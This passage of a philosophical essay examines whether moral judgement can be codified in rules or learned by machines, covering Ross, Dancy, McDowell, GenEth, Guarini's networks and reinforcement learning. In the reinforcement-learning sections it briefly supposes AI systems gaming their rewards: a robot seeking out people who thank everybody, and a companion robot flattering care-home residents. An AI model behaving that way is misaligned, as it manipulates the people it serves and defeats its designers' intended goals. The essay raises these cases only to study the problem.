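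Nearly all possible patterns have no description much shorter than the table itself. There are 2 to the power of 1,048,576 ways to fill in the table with "keep" or "break", and descriptions of fewer than a million binary digits can pick out only a tiny fraction of them. This doesn't show that morality has such a pattern. The ten-word rule "break the promise only if it would save a life" also fills in all 1,048,576 entries.

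Philosophers on both sides accept that moral facts supervene on other facts, which means that if two situations are alike in every non-moral respect, an action can't be right in one and wrong in the other. Each complete description of a case therefore has a single verdict, and every place in the table has an entry. But supervenience doesn't limit how irregular the entries are, so it doesn't guarantee a short rule. Chappell argues from supervenience that anyone who recognises a reason also recognises a rule that the same reason holds in any identical circumstances. He concludes that particularists and their opponents differ only in how fine-grained they think the rules are. This is right, but the difference between 21 numbers and a million is most of what matters to someone who has to write the rules.

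The Stanford Encyclopedia reports general agreement that a complete list of descriptions and verdicts would not be a set of moral principles. It would contain a great deal of irrelevant detail and wouldn't explain why anything was right. Still, the table of promises is finite, and anyone who could answer the 20 questions could look up the verdict. If 20 questions were enough, promise-breaking would be codifiable in the literal sense. So a particularist has to deny that any finite list of questions is enough. The case of the woman with the troubled friend probably supports this, since she kept meeting facts that her code did not cover.

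In practice a long finite list is nearly as bad as an infinite one. Someone who settled one entry a minute, day and night, would finish the table for 20 questions in about two years. Each additional question doubles the work, so 30 questions would take about two thousand years.

### Whether right actions must share a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the table cannot be arbitrary, because people learn to use moral words. A child hears adults call some actions right and others wrong, and before long she applies the words to actions nobody has discussed with her. Other speakers mostly understand her and often agree. The three philosophers argue that if right actions had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms, she could learn nothing from the examples and would be guessing in new cases. They conclude that right actions share a pattern that a principle could in theory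 describe.

McDowell agrees that it is remarkable that a pupil can learn from a few examples and a little explanation. But he thinks it would be even more remarkable if the pupil were learning a hidden formula, because the pupil would have to guess the whole formula from the same few examples. In his view, teaching works because the pupil, as a human being, already finds some situations similar to others, and the examples refine this sense of similarity.

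Humour may be an example of what he has in mind. People learn the word "funny" from examples and apply it to new jokes with a fair amount of agreement. Funny remarks are alike in that they amuse people with a certain sense of humour, but someone with no sense of humour who knew only the words and the circumstances might see no pattern in them. McDowell later made a similar claim about moral concepts, and philosophers call it shapelessness.

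The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes a weak version of this claim from a strong one. The weak version is that the meaning of "right" does not include any non-moral pattern, so someone might still discover one by studying right actions. The strong version is that there is no pattern to discover. Only the strong version refutes Jackson, Pettit and Smith, and reflecting on what moral words mean isn't enough to establish it. Their argument makes it unlikely that the table for promises is as irregular as it could be, but a description of the pattern could still take anywhere between 21 numbers and a million.

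McKeever and Ridge give a related argument from practical wisdom. A wise person judges reliably in a great variety of new situations, and they argue that this is possible only if a finite number of considerations matter and a finite number of conditions determine, in regular ways, when they matter. Critics reply that McKeever and Ridge exaggerate how far wisdom extends, and that a wise person may judge well in situations somewhat like those she knows but fail in utterly new ones. That seems true of most wise people, but it also weakens the case against codes, because a code that failed only where wise people fail would match their verdicts rather well.

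### Principles that leave the weighing open

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher and translator of Aristotle, proposed a set of principles listing seven kinds of duty, which include keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude and improving oneself. Each duty always counts, so the fact that an action would break a promise always counts against it, even when other duties make it the right thing to do. But when duties conflict, Ross says that "no general rules" can settle which is more stringent, and he leaves the weighing to judgement.

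Ross specifies whether each consideration counts for or against an act, but not how much it counts. On Berker's reading, a promise that counts for a great deal in one situation may count for little in another. Ross's theory is therefore only partly codified. A program could use his list to flag every broken promise, but it would need some other way to determine whether breaking the promise was wrong overall.

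Dancy thinks that even Ross's list goes too far. Berker gives the example of a borrowed book. Normally, having borrowed a book from you is a reason to return it to you, but particularists say it is no reason at all if you stole the book from someone else. Ross could answer that the reason is still there but the owner's claim outweighs it. Both sides would return the book to the owner, so the verdict doesn't show who is right. They might still disagree about whether I owe the thief an explanation for breaking my word, since on Ross's view I may. A particularist might reply that this is hard to believe, and many people would agree, but Ross's list could survive with a narrower principle about promises to return goods.

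Richard Holton takes a position between Ross and Dancy. He suggests that a sound principle contains an implicit "that's it" clause, so "lying is wrong" means that a lie is wrong if no other principle overrides this one given the facts. On this view, every moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all. This fits the experience of the woman with the weddings, who could always give a principle for her latest decision. Holton's view is of little use to a programmer, because a program can't check that no other principle applies unless it has all of them.

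### Prohibitions without exceptions

Some moral rules may hold in every case. Aristotle, the philosopher most often quoted against moral rules, accepted at least three. In Book 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, shortly after defining virtue as a mean, he says that not every action has a mean. He says there is no right way to commit adultery, theft or murder, so it makes no sense to ask whether someone committed adultery with the right woman at the right time.

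If such prohibitions are true, a few short rules can cover many cases. Suppose one of the 20 questions is whether breaking the promise would involve murder. The one-line rule "if yes, don't" settles half of the table, or 524,288 entries. Three such rules, each about a different feature, leave 131,072 entries unsettled. But those remaining entries contain nearly all the decisions people find difficult. A prohibition on murder doesn't help someone choose between a friend and a wedding, for example, because that choice rarely involves murder.

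It is also unclear how much Aristotle's examples depend on names that already imply wrongdoing. Murder means wrongful killing, so "never murder" has no exceptions partly because people don't call a killing murder if they think it was justified. Aquinas holds that someone in extreme need who takes what he needs from another's property is not, strictly speaking, stealing. In both cases the definition excludes the exceptions, so applying it requires judgement. Adultery is different, because one can usually establish whether a person is married without making a moral judgement. Chappell suggests rules against rape and torture as candidates for absolute prohibitions, and these rules also describe the action fairly specifically.

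Following an absolute rule need not be thoughtless. Chappell recalls the Roman general Regulus, whom the Carthaginians sent to Rome with a treaty proposal. They first made him swear to come back if the Senate refused it. He didn't try to persuade the Senate, and he returned to be tortured to death. Most commentators have admired this as a refusal to let threats govern him, though one could call it an obsession with rules. Chappell also thinks some virtues depend on rules more than others. Justice is largely a matter of working out what the rules imply, while love depends on them less, so someone might codify much of justice but very little of love.

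Wallace makes room for principles in a similar way. He agrees that a general principle probably couldn't specify a person's whole idea of a good life, but thinks McDowell's talk of a "conception of how to live" makes codification look harder than it need be. Perhaps moral principles only limit how people pursue their goals, and Wallace sees no general reason why those limits couldn't be stated. This is persuasive about morality in a narrow sense, but a prudent person also has to choose well among the many things that morality allows.

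### No rules, no complete rules, or no rules without judgement

Hardly anyone now defends the claim that there are no true moral rules, and the arguments give it little support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible version of particularism allows some principles but treats them as crutches that a morally sensitive person doesn't need and that may lead her into error. Chappell doubts even this weaker version, accepting that moral judgement may be possible without principles but comparing it to driving from Mexico to Alaska in reverse gear. People often reach their best judgements by asking how a principle applies to the case, as when someone thinks "I promised to be there, but this is an emergency".

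The claim that no complete set of rules exists is plausible but unproved. It is false if utilitarianism is true, and McDowell's argument assumes that utilitarianism is false. The claim also requires that there be no limit to the number of morally relevant features, which nobody has shown. People who think that honesty, loyalty and kindness matter in themselves have good reason to expect that no short code will fit their judgements, because every short code proposed so far has failed to.

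A complete rule might exist and still be hard to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares moral theory to the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" fully describes success but doesn't help anyone choose a share. The utilitarian principle may be similarly hard to use, since it depends on consequences that no one can fully foresee. So even if the utilitarians are right, people might still need judgement to apply any complete set of rules.

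This last claim has the best support, partly because defenders of principles accept much of it. McDowell remarks that any general formula will contain terms that raise hard cases of their own. Wallace, who rejects most of McDowell's case against principles, agrees that applying them takes perception and intelligence that no further set of principles supplies. To apply the rule "don't humiliate people in public", someone has to recognise which remarks would be humiliating, and a definition of "humiliating" would contain other words that also take judgment to apply.

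A programmer can stop this by choosing terms that a machine can check. She might replace "humiliating" with "mentions a person's weight, income or divorce". The program can then apply the rule without judgement, but it will miss a cruel nickname and block a man's joke about his own divorce. Replacing a vague term with an exact one removes hard cases but causes some wrong verdicts. There may be an exact term that avoids these errors, but nobody has found one for humiliation.

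Step 5 is therefore well supported if it means that no set of explicit rules can replace prudence without help from judgement. But this doesn't show that a person has to provide the judgement. Someone could write the rule about humiliation and leave a system trained on examples to decide which remarks humiliate people. Step 6 concerns whether the system would decide well.

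## What happens when moral rules are programmed

A rule-based moral program takes a description of the situation in fixed terms, finds the rules whose conditions match the description, resolves any conflict between those rules, and outputs an action. Aquinas's case of the entrusted goods is simple enough to program in full.

Suppose a programmer describes every case by answering four questions with yes or no. Has the owner asked for the goods? Are they a weapon? Is the owner out of his mind? Does he mean to attack the keeper's country? She then writes one general rule and two exceptions:

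- If the owner asks for the goods, return them.
- If the goods are a weapon and the owner is out of his mind, keep them.
- If the owner means to attack the keeper's country, keep them.

She also instructs the program to let an exception override the general rule. When Marcus, who has joined the enemy, asks for his sword, the answers are yes, yes, no and yes. The program matches both the general rule and the exception about attacking the country, applies the exception, and outputs "keep", none of which requires judgement.

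Marcus may say that he is about to desert and wants to sell the sword to pay for his journey home. To answer the fourth question, somebody has to decide whether to believe him before the program can start. The programmer could instead ask whether the owner's name is on the enemy's list of soldiers, which a clerk could check, but then the program would keep the deserter's sword and return a spy's.

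Judgement is also needed when the four questions miss something important. Suppose Marcus is sane and loyal, but a court has ordered the keeper to hold the sword as evidence in a murder trial. The program's description of this case is the same as for an ordinary request, so it returns the sword. Programming it to refer unusual cases to a person wouldn't help, because nothing in the description is unusual. The programmer can add a question about court orders, but only after someone has thought of it. She then has to decide what the program should do if a court orders the keeper to return a sword to a madman.

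### Rules learned from ethicists' verdicts

A programmer can avoid many such surprises by limiting the program to a narrow kind of case, and she doesn't have to write the rule herself. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have built systems that derive a rule from ethicists' verdicts. Their work is the strongest counterexample to step 5, because it produces explicit rules that ethicists mostly agree with.

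The early system MedEthEx advises health-care workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of a beneficial treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. In *MedEthEx*, Anderson et al. describe their system as an implementation of Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook. As in Ross's theory, several duties can conflict. According to Anderson, Anderson and Armen, the dilemma involved 18 possible combinations of three duties, and the system needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest. This is impressive, but 18 combinations are few enough that an ethicist could probably have settled them all by hand.

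Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other dilemmas. In their main example, a car can take control from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. An ethicist scores both options, taking control and leaving the driver in control, on five duties. A score of 1 means that the option satisfies the duty, −1 that it violates it, and 0 that it does neither. If a case needs finer distinctions, the ethicist can widen the scale to run from −2 to 2. The ethicist also decides which option is better, and the program subtracts the worse option's scores from the better one's. These are the differences for all six cases:

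| What the driver is doing | Better option | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaving in and out of the lane | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Speeding to hospital with a passenger | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
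| Braking for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Speeding greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Failing to brake for a person ahead | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The program then uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a logical rule that accepts every correct example and rejects every incorrect one. It makes the incorrect examples by swapping the two options, which reverses every sign in the table. It starts with a rule that accepts everything and tightens it until it rejects the incorrect examples. After the first case, the rule accepted any option that scored at most 1 point lower than the other on autonomy. This rule failed in the case of the weaving driver, where taking control was right even though it scored 2 points lower. So the program added an alternative, which accepts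 any option that does better at staying in lane.

From all six cases it derived a rule with five alternatives. One option is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

- It does better at staying in lane.
- It does better at preventing collisions.
- It does better at preventing harm.
- It does better at keeping to the speed limit and is at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

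Anderson and Anderson chose this method partly because they had already proved that fixed weights for each duty could not capture how the duties interact. A weighted sum failed for the same reason in the example of the funny remark.

To test the system, five ethicists each answered the same 28 questions. The questions covered driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and challenging a refusal of treatment. The ethicists gave the system's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on each question. But about 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85 per cent.

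The driving rule gets some cases wrong. Suppose a driver crosses the lane line to give a cyclist more room. The rule ranks taking control above leaving the driver in control because that would better keep the car in lane, but it also ranks them the other way around because leaving the driver in control would better prevent harm. The system counts two options as equally good when each ranks above the other, so it would treat staying in lane as no less important than the cyclist's safety.

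Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything an assisted-driving system should do, and they expect more cases to refine the rule. An ethicist could enter the cyclist as a seventh case, and the program would revise the rule by itself. It would also report a contradiction if two cases had identical scores but opposite verdicts, and the ethicist would then have to name a further duty or widen the scale. This improves on adding exceptions about swords by hand, but someone still has to think of cases like the cyclist and enter them.

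People also choose the dilemma and the two options, list the duties, score the options and supply the verdicts. Every new case needs scores too. In the hospital example, the car's evidence of an emergency is that the driver has set the GPS for a hospital, but a nurse late for her shift might have done the same. Deciding whether her speeding prevents harm is much like deciding whether Marcus means to attack. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, an account of a later adviser on medical ethics, likewise describes turning principles such as patient autonomy into measurable inputs as difficult.

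The Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. GenEth makes a good case that a short rule can cover much of a narrow practice once someone with judgement has described each situation. It gives less reason to expect one rule to cover everything a prudent person deals with, because each kind of dilemma needed its own duties, scores and verdicts.

### Exceptions to a rule about queues

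People often make exceptions to simple rules, and a programmer might hope to find what those exceptions have in common. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against jumping a queue. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and read 6 to 12 short stories about people who wanted to skip it. Participants answered yes or no to whether skipping was acceptable in each story. They also rated how it would affect the person skipping and the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

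An exception for people who aren't buying anything would not match the deli group's judgments about who may skip the line. About 85 per cent would let a customer go straight to the cashier to replace a dropped spoon, but only about 30 per cent would let someone interrupt with a series of questions about next week's catering order, although he wasn't buying anything either. Among customers who were buying something, nearly 90 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar go first, compared with about 30 per cent for someone who wanted another soda.

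People's ratings of what would happen if everyone skipped the queue were more strongly related to whether they accepted skipping it than any other rating was. Awad and colleagues infer that people consider this when they decide. They may, but people who had already decided that skipping the queue was wrong might rate its effects as worse for that reason. Whether people gave their ratings before or after their verdicts made no difference, which fits either explanation.

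They also found that ratings of the benefit to the person skipping the queue had no clear effect, and concluded that participants generally considered only the burden on others. This seems wrong. Their test compared people who had read the same story, so it could not detect an effect of differences in need between stories. Only about 20 per cent would let someone who just wanted a sandwich go first, compared with nearly 90 per cent for the diabetic, and the obvious difference between the two is how badly they need to be served. A follow-up with 403 participants, which *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) uses to test language models, varied how badly off people would be if they had to wait.

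The researchers built a model that links the place and the reason for skipping the queue to a person's ratings, and the ratings to a verdict. In a later test on answers they had held back, the model correctly predicted about 79 per cent of individual verdicts, as did a widely used machine-learning method. Judging by the published percentages, always predicting the majority's verdict on each story would have been right about 72 per cent of the time, so the ratings improved the predictions only slightly.

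The participants disagreed with one another, so 72 per cent is also close to the most that any rule could achieve if it gave everyone the same verdict on a story. About 44 per cent of the deli group, for example, would not let a customer skip the queue for a glass of tap water. A rule that failed to match all these people might still match a prudent person, but the study can't show whether it would, since Awad and colleagues say they studied what people think is right rather than what is right.

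### Whether a program would have enough time

A program with a complete set of rules and a good description of the case might still take too long to reach a decision. Stenseke (2023) argues in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that this is true of most problems that moral theories pose, at least if the program has to find the best possible answer.

Stenseke explains the difficulty with a salad bar. If the taste of a salad were just the sum of the tastes of its ingredients, a customer could go along the bar once and take everything he liked, making 30 decisions for 30 ingredients. But some ingredients, such as pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes, are delicious alone and horrible together. To be sure of the best salad, the customer may have to consider every combination. There are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of *n* ingredients, so 30 ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads. Considering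 one per second would take about 34 years.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. They call it intractable if the number grows faster, as 2ⁿ does. A faster machine helps less than one might expect. At a billion salads a second, 30 ingredients take about one second and 50 take 13 days, but 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which seems to be a slip.)

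Many moral choices can't be split into separate decisions. Someone deciding which of 30 relatives to invite to a funeral lunch can't consider them one by one, because a brother may behave well unless his former wife is there. Stenseke finds similar difficulties in predicting consequences, following general rules and learning from examples, and concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible.

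This difficulty applies to people as well as machines. A person would do far worse than a computer at comparing a billion guest lists, and Stenseke thinks his results also limit what moral theories can reasonably require of people. In practice, the relative who organises the lunch starts with the people who must be there, checks for the two or three well-known feuds, and stops. A program can do something similar. Stenseke notes that for many problems where finding the best solution is intractable, there are tractable methods that guarantee a solution close to the best.

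He asks whether people would be so willing to give up the best answer in a matter of life and death. They might not be willing, but they often have no choice. An ambulance driver who spent an hour finding the fastest route would be a bad driver. Many utilitarians hold that only the best available action is right. They could say that a program that settles for less sometimes acts wrongly, but the same would be true of people. If prudence means judging well in the time available, a prudent decision doesn't have to be the best possible one, and the intractability of finding the best one is no reason to think that a program couldn't make a prudent decision.

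### Whether a program would ever decide

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues from a different result in the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program would run for ever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop otherwise. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about every program.

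Passamonti applies this to machines that learn their moral principles from data. He imagines a military drone on its way to bomb enemy aircraft. Its sensors detect civilians gathering near the target, so it has to decide whether to abort. If its calculation never ended, the drone would carry out the strike without having decided to. Passamonti argues that no checking machine could guarantee that the drone would always reach a new decision, and that without this guarantee the drone is not a moral agent.

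Turing's result rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program will finish, and for many programs this is easy. The sword program has three rules to check, and GenEth's driving rule has five alternatives. After training, the formula in the court example does a fixed number of multiplications and additions for each case, so it always produces an answer. The court example is awkward for Passamonti because he aims his argument at systems that learn and leaves open whether it applies to machines with programmed rules.

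Engineers can also put a time limit on a program that might otherwise search forever. They could make the drone abort the strike if it has not reached a new decision within two seconds. A careful commander might give a human pilot the same order. The engineers make a moral decision when they choose aborting as the default, although Passamonti might object, perhaps rightly, that the drone doesn't make one when its time runs out.

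He also claims that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if only to continue the strike. He gives no evidence for this, and people sometimes freeze under pressure. If a moral agent must always decide in time, it is doubtful that any human is one.

### Weapons without a moral code

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons, which attack without a person directly controlling them, can't follow a moral code because there is none to program. They wanted an objection to such weapons that better sensors or faster computers would not remove. Their argument has two premises:

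1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.

They cite McDowell and Dancy, among others, for the second premise. They also draw on Hubert Dreyfus, who held that a list of separate instructions could never reproduce what people know by intuition. They admit they could be mistaken, but say that if they are right, their conclusion holds for every future machine as well.

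John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes about the ethics of technology, thinks both premises are too uncertain to support such a strong conclusion. He finds the second fairly plausible but isn't certain of it. He disputes the first because a machine could infer its own principles from many sample cases, or engineers might one day copy the workings of a human brain in a computer. Neither method would require anyone to write the principles down.

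His objection to the first premise is the stronger of the two, since engineers already train systems on examples. Without that premise, the argument applies only to weapons that run entirely on written rules, though it is quite persuasive against those. The laws of war forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a programmer would find "excessive" even harder to replace with an exact term than "humiliating".

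Danaher also considers whether a weapon without moral judgement might still be better than a soldier who has it. He imagines a soldier who knows when it is right to attack but is slow and misidentifies people, so he picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, while a machine does so 5 per cent of the time. It seems perverse to prefer the soldier for his better reasons, particularly from the point of view of the people he would kill by mistake.

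Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that just war theory requires combatants to act for the right reasons, which the machine could not do, however accurate it was. Like Sison and Redín's argument about the will, their objection concerns whether a machine can possess prudence, not whether it would choose badly. But Danaher's error rates are invented, and to measure real ones, somebody would first have to judge, case by case, which targets were legitimate. An engineer with thousands of such judgements could also train a weapon on them.

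## Whether examples can teach what rules leave out

A system trained on people's judgements does not need a written definition of "excessive" or "humiliating", because training adjusts the numbers in its formula, called weights, until its answers fit those judgements. This can settle a conflict between two considerations that nobody has ranked, as a very small example shows.

In one case, a man kills someone to escape a burden that others have forced on him. In another, he escapes the same burden by letting someone die. The trainer labels the killing −1 (impermissible) and the letting die 1 (permissible). The program has one weight for killing and one for escaping a burden, and it adds the weights of the features present in each case.

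If the weights start at 0.2 for killing and 0.4 for escaping a burden, the program's output for the case of killing is 0.6, which is 1.6 too high. The training procedure lowers both weights by a tenth of the error, to 0.04 and 0.24. The output for the case of letting die is then 0.24, which is 0.76 too low, so the procedure raises the weight for escaping a burden to 0.316. It doesn't change the weight for killing, because that case involved no killing.

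After many repetitions, the weights settle at −2 for killing and 1 for escaping a burden, the only values that fit both labels. Killing counts against an action twice as much as escaping a burden counts for it, although nobody wrote that rule. The program also gives −2 to a killing with no burden to escape, a case that was not in its examples.

If a network has only two weights, anyone can read its rule off them. This is much harder with hundreds of weights in several layers, so a network may give the right answers without anyone being able to state the rule behind them.

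### Guarini's networks

The philosopher Marcello Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, trained a neural network on cases much like these to explore Dancy's suggestion that such networks might show how people could learn right from wrong without moral principles. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach 2007) reports that the network learned from 22 cases. In one permissible case, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved. In one impermissible case, he kills her and makes a lot of money.

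The network was relatively good at classifying 38 further cases. But its answers could be biased by sex unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. It also couldn't give a principle or reason for any of its answers. Guarini concluded that a network might classify cases without principles, but that reclassifying them without principles, as people do when they think again, was more of a problem.

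Guarini later trained a larger network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Each case combined an agent, either killing or letting die, and a selection from six motives and eight consequences. The network received a case one phrase at a time and stored its earlier results in a kind of working memory. It learned much better when it classified each part of a case as it arrived. Some networks could not learn the cases at all if they gave a classification only at the end of each case.

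The training set contained four cases of killing to escape an imposed burden and four of letting someone die to escape one. The test set contained 33 of each. The network classed all the killings as impermissible and all the cases of letting someone die as permissible.

To find out how the network did this, Guarini gave it "Jack kills Jill" with nothing added, and it classified the case as impermissible. He then replaced the action with a blank and kept the escape from the burden, and it classified the case as permissible. He infers that in this network killing counts against an action, escaping a burden counts in favour, and killing has more weight. This looks more like Ross's theory than Dancy's. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* also questions whether such networks support Dancy.

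A particularist could reply that the network only shows how regular Guarini's labels were. He trained it to classify these killings as wrong, and a network that learns a regular set of labels will have a regular internal structure. Also, anyone who describes a killing as self-defence has already done much of the moral judging. Still, the network does show that a learner can pick up the relative importance of two considerations from verdicts alone.

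### Aristotle and learning by trial

Berberich and Diepold think Aristotle's ethics recommends this way of building machines, because it makes virtue depend on learning and habit. But they would probably not recommend Guarini's cases. They dismiss the trolley problem as bookish because it gives no feedback and is already marked as a moral problem. In that problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In their own example, an elderly woman gets on a bus with no free seats, and a passenger has to notice her before making the easy decision to stand up.

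Berberich and Diepold prefer reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, observes the result and receives a number called a reward. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. They suggest that a moral reward could come from people's reactions, the machine's reflection on its past actions, and watching people of outstanding character.

Berberich and Diepold consider the reward the main difficulty. For Aristotle the aim is a good human life, which no instrument measures, so an engineer has to use something measurable that usually goes with it. But a measure tends to lose its value once someone aims at it. School grades are a fair guide to education until a student cares only about grades. Similarly, a robot rewarded when people thank it might learn to stay near people who thank everybody. Berberich and Diepold propose keeping the machine always uncertain about what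 its reward is, so that it has less reason to push one measure to extremes. This seems sensible, but the machine would still need evidence about what to aim at.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to teach a program through imitation. The program observes someone's behaviour, infers which reward she was most probably pursuing, and learns to pursue it too, so nobody has to write her aims down. The inference can be wrong, since a passenger who gives up her seat may be kind or may be getting off at the next stop. Further observation would usually show which, but it might take years to expose a careful swindler.

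The program also needs good people to observe. Berberich and Diepold consider Plutarch's biographies and religious texts, but think they contain too few examples and describe situations too unlike ours. They suggest recording large numbers of ordinary people in test situations instead. These people would not always act well, but Berberich and Diepold expect them to behave better than usual because they know they are being recorded. Even if they do, the records would show how people behave when watched, which is a strange basis for teaching virtue.

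Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, points out that people disagree about who is a moral exemplar. He would rather have a machine learn which traits help it towards a goal, which plays the role of Aristotle's flourishing. On his account, the virtues depend on the machine's job, so a companion robot for the elderly needs different ones from a self-driving car. He builds on work by Howard and Muntean, who treat virtues as dispositions that a system refines by learning patterns in moral data. In *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)*, these data describe how people typically behave, which is not always how a prudent person would behave.

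Somebody still has to define flourishing for a companion robot. If the robot's reward is how contented the residents say they are, it may learn to flatter them. Stenseke also had little earlier work to draw on. He cites a survey of more than 50 attempts to build ethical machines, none of which focused mainly on virtue ethics.

One good answer to the claim that machines can only follow rules is that neurons follow a simple rule too. Each neuron either fires fully or not at all, yet a brain of about 86 billion neurons can support thinking that isn't rule-following in the same sense. The comparison doesn't show that any artificial network has reached the flexibility prudence requires.

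### Unfamiliar cases and practice on people

Distributional shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it later has to handle. Berberich and Diepold compare it to moving to a country where the manners a person grew up with offend people.

Suppose the ten thousand deposit disputes all date from peacetime, so that the answer to "has the owner joined the enemy?" is always no. Training never changes the weight for that question, just as it left the weight for killing unchanged when the case involved no killing. When war comes, the system will still use the arbitrary weight it started with. It may be right about 99 per cent of peacetime disputes and still return Marcus's sword to him after he has joined the enemy.

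A keeper who has known only peace has never seen such a case either, but he has learned from outside the law of deposits what swords are for and what enemies do with them. So part of the problem is that the dataset is narrow, and an engineer can train on much broader material, as the makers of language models do.

Berberich and Diepold would reduce the shift by letting machines learn in the real world, but they see two obstacles. First, the morally extreme situations, where mistakes do the most harm, are so rare that a machine would have to wait a very long time to learn from them. Staging an emergency is morally questionable if the danger is real, and without real danger the situation is unrealistic. Second, a reinforcement learner has to try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they work better, which could be disastrous when people's lives are at stake.

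They conclude that realistic simulation may be the best option, together with limits on what a machine may try in the real world. This seems to conflict with their earlier claim that experience is useless unless it comes from reality. They should give up the earlier claim, since pilots learn to handle engine failure in simulators. But the designers of a flight simulator know how aircraft behave. Someone who simulates a family quarrel has to decide how each relative will react and which intervention deserves the reward, so the machine can learn little about families that its designer didn't already believe.

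### Ranking principles

Groff and Symons think training will fail in hard cases, however good the examples are. In their view, a trained system can act only on a probability distribution over its training set or on rules someone used to train it. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (Blog of the APA, 2020) similarly describes such systems as limited to fitting statistical curves to data.

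Guarini's test cases show that a system can do more than repeat the answers in its examples. Groff and Symons don't claim otherwise, since they allow for the sake of argument that a system could handle new routine cases. A system's answers do depend on its examples and on how it extends them, but much the same is true of a person, whose judgement depends on what has happened to her and on what she was born able to learn. Groff and Symons therefore need to name some particular thing that people can get from experience and machines cannot.

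Groff and Symons say that rules leave out the ability to rank competing principles. They imagine a system that has learned respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another. The two principles may conflict when a hospital is short of a treatment. Groff and Symons ask whether a third training set would teach the system which principle to apply, and whether what it learned from that set would also need to be ranked.

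This regress starts only if the training treats respect and fairness separately. A verdict on a case where they conflict already ranks one above the other. Groff and Symons give the example of a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums but could fulfil a lifelong wish to hear the band Primus by breaking the promise. They think at least some people would forgive him. Suppose the records contain that verdict and another that blames him for leaving a colleague's dog unfed to go to the same concert. If *g*, *c* and *d* are the weights of the geraniums, the concert and the dog, the verdicts require *c* > *g* and *d* > *c*. Together they imply *d* > *g*, so the system has also ranked the dog above the geraniums, although neither verdict compares the two directly.

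The right ranking may change with the circumstances. For example, respect may matter more than fairness when caring for a patient, but less when setting a budget. The system then needs weights for combinations of features and more examples to learn them from, but it doesn't need separate training in ranking. Someone could also write the rankings by hand. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives sample rankings for well-known dilemmas. In a version of the trolley problem where one person's death is the means of saving five, it ranks the rule against using a person as a means above the goal of saving many people. But a ranking written for one dilemma doesn't help with one that nobody has written about.

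The regress would also apply to people. If nobody could rank two principles without a further lesson, a child who had learned to be honest and kind would need a lesson in ranking honesty against kindness, then another in how to apply that lesson. Groff and Symons avoid this by stipulating that wise people have a power of prudence that they have cultivated over time. If cultivating it means practising on cases, it is unclear why practice would stop the regress for a child but not for a machine.

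They could reply that prudence is not a regularity. In their view, someone who describes it as one says only that the wise person "reliably identifies the correct course of action". This may be a good objection to theories that reduce all powers to regular sequences of events. But to match a prudent person's verdicts, a system would only have to identify the correct action reliably. The objection is about what prudence is, and it leaves open whether a machine could be as reliable.

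Two of their other worries are more serious. Their example of a choice between art and loyalty is the painter Gauguin, who left his wife and children to paint in Tahiti. Some people excuse him because the paintings are so good, and others don't. A trainer who wants to include this case has no agreed verdict to record, and the same is true of many decisions people want advice about.

They also expect a trained system to be a conformist, like an adolescent who follows his friends, because training pulls its answers towards whatever is normal in the data. That is a danger if the data are ordinary opinions. The example of learned ethics in *Taking Principles Seriously* is a system trained on lay people's perceptions of fairness. Conforming to the verdicts of a few wise people would be better, but a system trained on those verdicts would also copy their mistakes, and nothing in its training would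 lead it to question them. Guarini's difficulty with reclassification supports Groff and Symons here. A prudent person sometimes changes her mind, and a record of her past verdicts may not show what would make her do so.

### A shared sense of what is similar

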